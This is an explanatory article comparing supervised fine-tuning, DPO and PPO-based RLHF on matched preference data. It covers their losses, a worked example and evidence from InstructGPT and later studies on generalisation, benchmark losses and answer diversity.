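# Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO compared on the same data

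## The three methods and what "the same data" can mean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are methods for training a language model to give better answers. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. At this stage the model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. The three methods address this using judgements about answers, made by people or by another language model. SFT trains the model to imitate good answers. DPO trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. RLHF first fits a separate scoring model to such pairs, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

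RLHF with PPO became the standard recipe through InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they were trained in three steps: SFT on written answers, a reward model trained on comparisons, and PPO. Each step had its own set of prompts (about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000), so the gain from PPO over SFT in that work combines a different algorithm with additional data. DPO followed in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the full pipeline in the open, and that most openly released "aligned" models had gone through SFT only. DPO offered a way to pursue the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A long argument began over which method is better, and much of it depends on what a comparison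 holds equal.

### Base models, demonstrations and preference pairs

The base model in a comparison is the model every method starts from. It can be a raw text predictor or a model that has already gone through some SFT. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started both methods from Tülu 2 13B, an open model already trained on a broad set of instructions and answers.

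A demonstration is a prompt and an answer for the model to imitate, with the answer written by a person or another model. A preference pair is a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. The prompt is usually written $x$, the chosen ("winning") answer $y_w$ and the rejected ("losing") answer $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

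Researchers can turn any preference pair into a demonstration by keeping the chosen answer and discarding the rejected one. Most studies use this method to train SFT and DPO on the same data. A chosen answer can still be poor, however, because it only had to be better than the rejected one.

It also matters who wrote the answers. In the textbook version of RLHF, the SFT model writes both answers in each pair. Public datasets are more mixed. UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B, and GPT-4 judged them. The version that Ivison and colleagues used has about 61,000 pairs. A small model trained to imitate the chosen answers is partly copying a much stronger model.

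### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the following loss over a set of demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model generates the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. It is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, which is strongly negative for a whole answer. For a 50-token answer in which each token has a probability of 45%, the log-probability is about −40.

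Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the demonstration's earlier tokens. Every token has equal weight in the loss, whether it carries the substance of the answer or only its phrasing. The loss has no term for any other answer. Since probabilities sum to one, some other answers must become less likely, but nothing in the data determines which ones.

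### The reward model and PPO

RLHF usually starts from an SFT model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and add one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. They then train it under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In this model, the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

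$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A difference of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

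Adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt changes nothing in this loss. The derivation of DPO below depends on that fact.

With the reward model in place, the goal is to find a language model whose answers score well without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

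The second term is the KL penalty, which is the KL divergence multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

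Text consists of discrete tokens, so ordinary gradient descent cannot run backwards through the act of sampling an answer. Reinforcement learning gets around this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to language models, it runs as a loop:

1. The current model writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. These are on-policy samples, meaning answers from the very model in training.
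2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The training program credits the score to the last token, and subtracts $\beta(\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at every token as the KL penalty.
3. A value model, which trains alongside the language model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the actual outcome and this estimate is the advantage, $A_t$.
4. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits.
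5. The loop begins again, with new answers from the updated model.

The limits in step 4 come from PPO's clipped objective, which the optimiser maximises. Write $\rho_t$ for the token's current probability divided by its probability at the moment of sampling. Then

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

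With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once the token is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it. The model has to generate new answers before it can gain from raising the probability further. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without this limit on seven simulated robot tasks. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

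PPO is computationally demanding. It uses four models, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook: the one in training, the frozen reference, the reward model and the value model. (GRPO, a newer algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, doesn't use a value model.) In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, generating the answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. PPO also requires many small implementation choices. Their implementation copies the value model's starting weights from the reward model and gives a large negative reward, such as −10, to any answer that reaches the length limit. Other open implementations differ on these points, so two studies that both report results for "PPO" may have run noticeably different procedures.

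### DPO and the ideal solution it shares with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues kept the RLHF objective and worked out its exact solution on paper. The derivation is short. Fix a prompt $x$ and consider every possible distribution $\pi$ over answers. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. With $u(y)$ as shorthand for $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the problem becomes

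$$\min_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{u(y)}$$

The denominator $u(y)$ is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one. The expression then becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

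$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The ideal model is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e^{5}$, about 148, when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by a factor of 1.6 when $\beta = 1$.

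Nobody can compute this distribution directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers. PPO approaches it by trial and error. DPO takes another route, which begins by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Now put the trainable model in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for an answer's log-ratio, which is how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's. The result is a loss that contains nothing but log-probabilities of stored answers:

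$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta\Delta_\theta(y)$ as the score. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the current model orders the pair badly, so pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little.

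DPO and PPO thus have the same target. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO return the same model if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions, every training stage reaches its exact optimum, and the language model can represent the optimal distribution. This holds however few pairs there are and whatever answers they cover. PPO's fresh samples add no human judgements, since the reward model that scores them learned from the same pairs.

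If an experiment on the same pairs finds a gap between DPO and PPO, one of the conditions has failed. A reward model and a language model trained on the same finite set of pairs can generalise differently to answers outside it. Both methods also stop short of the optimum, possibly by different amounts. Sampling differs too, because PPO keeps correcting the answers that the model currently gives, while DPO only adjusts the stored ones. Swamy and colleagues measured a gap even with the same pairs, SFT checkpoint and number of gradient steps.

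SFT on chosen answers has a different target from DPO and PPO. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. If the reference model wrote both answers in every pair, an answer has two chances to appear in each pair, so its share among the chosen answers is at most twice its probability under the reference model. The ideal solution of DPO and PPO has no such limit. SFT can exceed the limit when the chosen answers come from a stronger model, which is another reason to check who wrote them.

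### One pair, worked through

In this example, the prompt is a forum post, the answers are two summaries of it, and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper. The reference model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so it is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely to generate the rejected summary.

Before training, the trained model and the reference model are identical. Both log-ratios are zero, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the model gives −39 for the chosen summary and −42 for the rejected one. The chosen summary has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 4:

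$$0.1\times\big[(-39+40) - (-42+38)\big] = 0.1\times(1+4) = 0.5, \qquad -\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, and the chosen summary is now about 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Four fifths of the improvement came from making the rejected summary less likely. For a single pair, the loss has no minimum and can keep falling as the margin grows, so where the model ends up depends on the number of training steps, the learning rate and the effect of other pairs.

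SFT uses only the chosen summary. Its loss on this pair falls from 40 to 39, and the rejected summary's change from −38 to −42 does not affect it. If the rejected summary had instead risen from −38 to −37, the SFT loss would still be 39, but the DPO loss would be back at 0.693 because the gap between the two summaries would not have changed.

DPO can also make the chosen summary less likely than it was before training. Log-probabilities of −41 and −44 give the same DPO loss as −39 and −42, since the margin over the reference is again 5, but the SFT loss has risen from 40 to 41. Lambert's lecture shows this in a DPO run on the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the log-probability of the chosen answers can fall as the margin widens.

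RLHF uses the pair only to train the reward model. If the reward model learns to score the chosen summary 0.5 higher than the rejected one, its loss is also 0.474. PPO then has the language model write new summaries of the post and trains it on those, using the reward model's scores, rather than on the two stored summaries. If PPO reached the ideal solution for this reward model, the odds of the chosen summary over the rejected one would rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, from 1:7 to 20:1, the same odds as for the DPO-trained model in the example.

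### A ledger for 10,000 pairs

Suppose a team has 10,000 preference pairs, each with a different prompt, and runs all three methods on them with one pass over the stored answers. For PPO, assume the model writes four answers to each prompt during training.

| | SFT on chosen answers | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Stored answers in training | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 (reward model only) |
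| New answers from the model in training | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Models in use during the main training stage | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The team pays for the same 10,000 judgements with all three methods, although SFT uses them only to choose which answers to keep. The amounts of text and computation differ. In PPO, the model has to generate 40,000 new answers token by token, and the reward, reference and value models have to process each one before an update.

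A method can process more text and still take less time to train. Ivison and colleagues describe their DPO and PPO runs as using "exactly the same data", and add in a footnote that PPO uses additional generations while the amount of labelled data is the same. On UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs, their DPO run made three passes over both answers, processing roughly 365,000 answers. Their reward model made one pass, processing about 122,000 answers, and PPO then generated one new answer per prompt, about 61,000. By that count, DPO processed twice as much text, but it took 9 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model, against 3 days for PPO plus roughly 10 hours for the reward model.

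The amount of computation PPO needs also depends on its settings. In a separate test, the same team generated answers in batches of 512 prompts instead of 64. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. A study that matches methods on computation has to choose which version of PPO to use.

### What a study can hold equal

"Matched data" therefore means little unless we know what a study matched. No comparison can hold everything equal, because PPO, unlike DPO, trains on fresh samples, which add text and computation. What to match depends on the question being studied.

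| What the study holds equal | What a difference between methods then measures |
|---|---|
| Base model | The effect of a whole recipe, with method and data combined |
| Prompts | Whether a method does better without training on a wider range of requests |
| Labels | How much each method gets out of the same judgements |
| Annotation cost | What a fixed budget for human work buys |
| Samples | Whether the learning rule matters once the supply of fresh answers is equal |
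| Computation | The best use of a fixed amount of hardware time |
| Tuning effort | Whether a method wins without a longer search for good settings |

The methods should at least start from the same base model, but that alone supports only weak conclusions. If a DPO model is compared with the SFT model it started from, the difference reflects the extra training stage and its extra data as much as it reflects DPO. A fairer control gives the SFT model the same additional answers. Rafailov and colleagues included one called Preferred-FT, which continues SFT on the chosen answers.

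Prompts are easy to overlook because they carry no labels. In the summarisation experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, but PPO trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts. DPO did better despite having fewer prompts. Ivison and colleagues removed this difference in prompts in their main comparison by drawing PPO's prompts from the preference dataset.

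*Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of what a fixed annotation budget buys, follows the usual design for sharing labels between SFT and DPO. It builds the SFT set from the chosen answers in the same preference pairs that later train DPO. DPO then starts from the resulting SFT model, so its score reflects SFT followed by DPO.

A shared codebase does not guarantee this kind of match. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, fixed the model family, optimiser and learning-rate schedule across methods, with the stated aim of varying only the loss function. Both kinds of training data came from the same 7,473 school mathematics problems, but SFT trained on the problems' reference solutions, while the preference pairs contained answers generated by the model. A difference between SFT and DPO in that study can therefore reflect both the loss and the source of the answers. The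 comparison is much cleaner among methods that all learn from the stored pairs.

Matching the methods on annotation cost deliberately allows their data to differ. A demonstration and a comparison may cost different amounts to produce, so a team with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each to buy. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studies how to divide one annotation budget between SFT and the later preference or reinforcement learning stage. The result is useful for planning a project, but it does not show which method improves a model more given the same example.

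Matching methods on samples makes it harder to match them on computation. Swamy and colleagues largely isolated the effect of the training answers by applying the DPO loss to stored pairs and to fresh pairs, with the same settings and number of gradient steps. To make the fresh pairs, they had the model write 25 answers per prompt and kept the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Generating these answers and training the reward model took extra computation, so the total computation differed even though the number of updates was the same. To match the totals, researchers would have to give the method that uses less computation something more, such as extra passes over the data or a larger model.

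Tuning effort is the hardest item to equalise, and studies often report little about it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selected the DPO and PPO settings and checkpoints with the highest win rate against the SFT baseline on held-out prompts, without using the final test scores. In their simplest task, writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues instead ran each method at several strengths of the constraint, 22 runs in all, and compared the reward that each reached at a given distance from the reference model. They did not meaningfully tune $\beta$ for DPO in their summarisation experiment.

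A fair comparison tunes each method separately, even when the methods share a parameter. The $\beta$ in DPO's loss and the $\beta$ in PPO's objective come from the same formula, but after pilot runs on two datasets, Ivison and colleagues chose 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO with their standard reward model. They had also tried 0.01 for PPO, which would have matched the DPO setting but made the comparison less fair.

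## What PPO added to supervised models trained on human feedback

Two OpenAI studies, one on summaries in 2020 and the InstructGPT study in 2022, established PPO as an improvement on SFT. In both, people clearly preferred the PPO models' outputs. However, the PPO models were trained using a reward model, which had learned from a large set of human judgements that the SFT baseline never trained on. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

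### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters to reproduce those summaries, which gave them the SFT models. Hired labelers then compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. The team trained reward models on these comparisons and ran PPO on the SFT models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

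Labelers compared each model's summary with the one the original poster had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summary 61% of the time, and that of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win about half of these comparisons, so the labelers judged the PPO models' summaries to be better than the posters' summaries, which the models were first trained to imitate.

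Part of the gain came from length. The PPO models wrote summaries near the upper end of the permitted length, and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. After a statistical correction for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's preference rate fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7, and gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger PPO model's summaries, 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the posters' own. The PPO models did better on accuracy, coherence and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), with the widest gap on coverage. Extra words also help coverage more directly than they help accuracy or coherence.

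PPO's advantage carried over to news articles, which neither model had trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model trained on Reddit scored 4.41 out of 7, and the PPO model scored 5.25. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40. The PPO summaries were again longer, averaging 175 characters against 127 for SFT. By the team's estimates of how ratings rise with length, the extra 48 characters account for between a fifth and a half of the gap between the SFT and PPO scores.

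### How much of the gain needed reinforcement learning?

Stiennon and colleagues also used their reward models without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged SFT model writes n summaries and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model, and that PPO's contribution was to train the model to write a similarly good summary in one sample.

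PPO moved much further from the SFT model than best-of-n did to reach this result. The KL divergence from the SFT model was 14 for the larger PPO model and 18 for the smaller one. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.2 even when choosing among 512 summaries.

Moving further from the supervised model also risks over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The team trained a series of PPO models against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the weakest penalties, its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. A comparison between PPO and SFT therefore depends on where the PPO run stops.

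Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not test whether SFT would have improved as much if the same human effort had gone into demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, and a fair supervised baseline would have needed about as many hours of writing good summaries, which they considered too expensive.

The SFT models were also imitating Reddit users, while the reward models learned from labelers whom the researchers had trained in their own criteria. Labelers using the same criteria then judged the final summaries, which may explain some of PPO's lead. PPO also drew on a larger pool of 287,790 posts because it doesn't need written summaries for training.

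The team also gathered the comparisons in rounds, and in more than 8,000 of the final pairs both summaries came from the same earlier PPO model. The reward model was therefore trained on human judgments of the kind of text PPO produces, which a fixed public dataset of preference pairs doesn't provide.

### InstructGPT: 73% or 85%?

Ouyang and colleagues extended the same method from a single task to the mixed requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's models. They trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 labelers. Labelers from the same team wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers for the reward model and judged the results, which removes one weakness of the summarisation study. For each reward-model prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs.

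Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 on 85% of prompts, which is the figure people usually quote from this work. That GPT-3 model had received no fine-tuning, so the 85% includes the gain from SFT. When the comparison was with the SFT model of the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time.

| Opponent, 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's win rate | What InstructGPT had in addition |
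|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | SFT, reward model and PPO |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% | The same, against a better-prompted opponent |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | Reward model, PPO and further prompts |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | Customer-style demonstrations, reward model and PPO |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | Customer-style demonstrations, reward model and PPO |

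These win rates do not form a single scale. InstructGPT's margin over GPT-3 with worked examples is about the same as its margin over the SFT model, yet the SFT model ranks clearly above GPT-3 with examples in the study's main evaluation. Subtracting 73 from 85 therefore does not measure the contribution of SFT.

FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on each to check whether any broad set of instructions would do as well as their own data. They used up to roughly a million examples per model and chose the version with the highest reward-model score. The T0 model won only 26.8% of comparisons against the SFT model, and the FLAN model 29.8%, although the SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations. By this measure, replacing public task data with suitable demonstrations made about as much difference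 as adding the reward model and PPO afterwards. The likely reason is the mix of tasks, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Some of InstructGPT's other well-known results also compare it with GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. That difference reflects the full training recipe, so it doesn't show what PPO added to SFT.

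### What the 73% includes

The SFT and PPO models behind the 73.4% differed in more than the training algorithm.

| | SFT baseline | PPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Demonstrations | The same demonstrations, plus rankings on 33,207 prompts |
| Prompts in the main training stage | 12,725, of which 89% came from labelers | 31,144, all from customers |
| Passes over the demonstrations | 16 | 2, with some pretraining text mixed in |
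| Basis for choosing the final version | Reward-model score | Human ratings |
| Computation at the largest size, in petaflop/s-days | 4.9 | 60 |

The largest difference is that only the PPO model was trained on the rankings, through the reward model. The rankings still affected the SFT model indirectly, because the team used reward-model scores to choose which SFT checkpoint to keep, which made the baseline stronger. The SFT models' loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after one pass over the data, but reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with more passes. PPO's reported gain would have been larger if the team had chosen the SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss, because that baseline would have been weaker.

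The choice of prompts favoured PPO. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. PPO training used prompts from other customers, while SFT used mostly prompts that labelers had written. The PPO prompts were closer in length to the test prompts, averaging 166 tokens, compared with 408 for the SFT prompts and 115 for the test prompts.

PPO also started from a different SFT model than the one used as the baseline. This model had made two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The difference probably matters little, because the team tried starting models with one or two passes and different shares of pretraining text, and found that the choice had fairly little effect on PPO's results.

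Further SFT on the answers that labelers ranked highest, like the Preferred-FT baseline in the DPO paper, would have helped a great deal as a control. Ouyang and colleagues mention that others could try imitating a subset of the comparison data. Without that control, the 73.4% result is good evidence for adding a preference stage after SFT, but much weaker evidence for using PPO in that stage.

### Losses on public benchmarks

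PPO increased human preference for the models but lowered many of their scores on standard tests of reading, translation and common sense. The team calls such a loss an "alignment tax". The table gives the largest models' scores when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
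| DROP, reading with simple reasoning (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT had already lowered the model's scores on translation, SQuADv2 and HellaSwag. On the first four tests, the PPO model scored a further 8 to 14 points below the SFT model. On DROP without worked examples in the prompt, by contrast, GPT-3 scored 27.5, SFT 15.8 and PPO 13.1, so most of the loss was already present in the SFT model.

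The last column shows the remedy. During PPO, the team also trained the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds one term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. With $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every answer sampled in PPO, the model recovered most of the lost ground, though training took twice as long. Labelers' preferences barely changed. The name InstructGPT normally refers to this version, and the 73.4% belongs to it.

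A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for pretraining updates. The team tested this on the smallest model, leaving those updates out and using the original GPT-3 as the reference model. They raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value of 0.02. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A plausible explanation is that the penalty applies only to answers the model writes to customer prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't require.

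Even with pretraining updates, the quality of the answers depended on the KL penalty. Human ratings were best when its coefficient $\beta$ was around 0.01 or 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. Longer training made some benchmark scores fall again. When the smallest model was trained on 512,000 PPO samples instead of 256,000, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

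Losses of this kind still occur. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, ends with an RLHF stage that uses prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably weakened other abilities, most visibly coding. The team then ran the final stage on the 75,815 of 112,052 prompts that passed a validity filter. The choice of prompts can thus matter even when, as here, a ready-made reward model supplies all the scores and the dataset's preference labels are not used.

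Benchmarks can also exaggerate a gain. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Ouyang and colleagues first scored answers to it automatically, using models trained to do so. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, these models classified 25% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers as both true and informative, compared with 27% of the SFT model's and 75% of the PPO model's. Human raters found improvements over GPT-3 that the paper describes as small but significant. Ouyang and colleagues credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, with pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated PPO's gains, so the near-tripling from SFT to PPO is not a reliable measure of truthfulness.

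### Unfamiliar inputs

Both OpenAI studies compared PPO with SFT mainly on the kind of prompt used in training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the inputs change. They included best-of-16 to separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. All their main models start from LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. For summarisation, they trained their own models on the Reddit data. For general instructions, they used finished models from AlpacaFarm, a research framework for methods that learn from feedback. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

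In summarisation, best-of-16 beat PPO, and PPO beat SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three methods did worse on news by similar amounts, so PPO was no more robust than SFT to the change of material.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news than on Reddit because the SFT model wrote weaker candidates, and that the reward model still chose well among them. The reward model's agreement with human preferences fell only slightly, from 75.8% of Reddit pairs to 71.6% of news pairs, and people also agree with each other less often about news summaries. The performance of best-of-16 fell as much as that of SFT, and it should have fallen more if the reward model had also failed on news.

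On general instructions, PPO beat best-of-16, and both beat SFT. The paper does not investigate why the order changed, but it notes that the tasks and training procedures differ in several ways. It also tests the models on two sets of instructions that differ from the training instructions. On AlpacaEval, a collection of requests from various public datasets, all three methods' performance relative to the reference answers fell by about the same amount. In direct comparisons with SFT, however, the win rates of PPO and best-of-16 rose by about 3.5 points. On the harder set, where instructions have several steps that build on one another, PPO held up much better than SFT.

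PPO thus gave better answers than SFT on every test set. It may also *generalise* better, meaning that its performance drops less when inputs change, but the evidence for this is narrower and comes mainly from the multi-step instructions and one set of models.

Later work suggests that the broader claim depends on how the models are trained. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the influential phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to a 2025 study of synthetic tasks by Chu and colleagues, and notes that the experiments behind this view differ widely. Some used demonstrations without long worked reasoning, and others trained only briefly. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that ordinary SFT generalises strongly when the prompts are diverse and the demonstrations include step-by-step reasoning. Much of this debate concerns reasoning tasks rather than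 answers judged for their overall quality, so it doesn't overturn the result on multi-step instructions. It does suggest that an SFT model's weakness may be due as much to narrow demonstrations as to the method.

### Less variety in the answers

Kirk and colleagues also found a clear drawback to PPO in the variety of its summaries. They had the summarisation models write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of the same post differed. The first measure counts distinct words and short phrases, the second compares meanings using sentence embeddings, and the third checks how often sentences contradict or imply each other. PPO's summaries were much more alike than SFT's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third.

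They then compared summaries of different posts, one per post. PPO was again less varied than SFT, but only slightly. Best-of-16 was as varied as SFT or more so on the measures of wording and meaning. Since best-of-16 uses the same reward model, something in the reinforcement learning, not just the reward model, contributes to PPO's tendency to write similar text for different inputs. This evidence is limited to summarisation. Early tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts and PPO's answers there were longer.

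Optimising the RLHF objective should reduce variety somewhat, because its ideal solution shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. With the $\beta = 0.05$ that Kirk and colleagues used, a reward advantage of 0.5 raises one answer's odds over another by a factor of about 22,000. A model close to this ideal would mostly produce a few high-scoring summaries.

In the experiment, raising the KL penalty $\beta$ lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also made summaries of the same post *less* varied. By the same reasoning, a larger $\beta$ should have kept the model closer to the SFT model and restored some of its variety. That reasoning applies to a fully optimised model, which actual PPO training evidently does not produce. Users therefore cannot rely on a larger penalty to trade quality for variety. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice where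 variety is essential, as in story writing or in generating many candidates for later selection.

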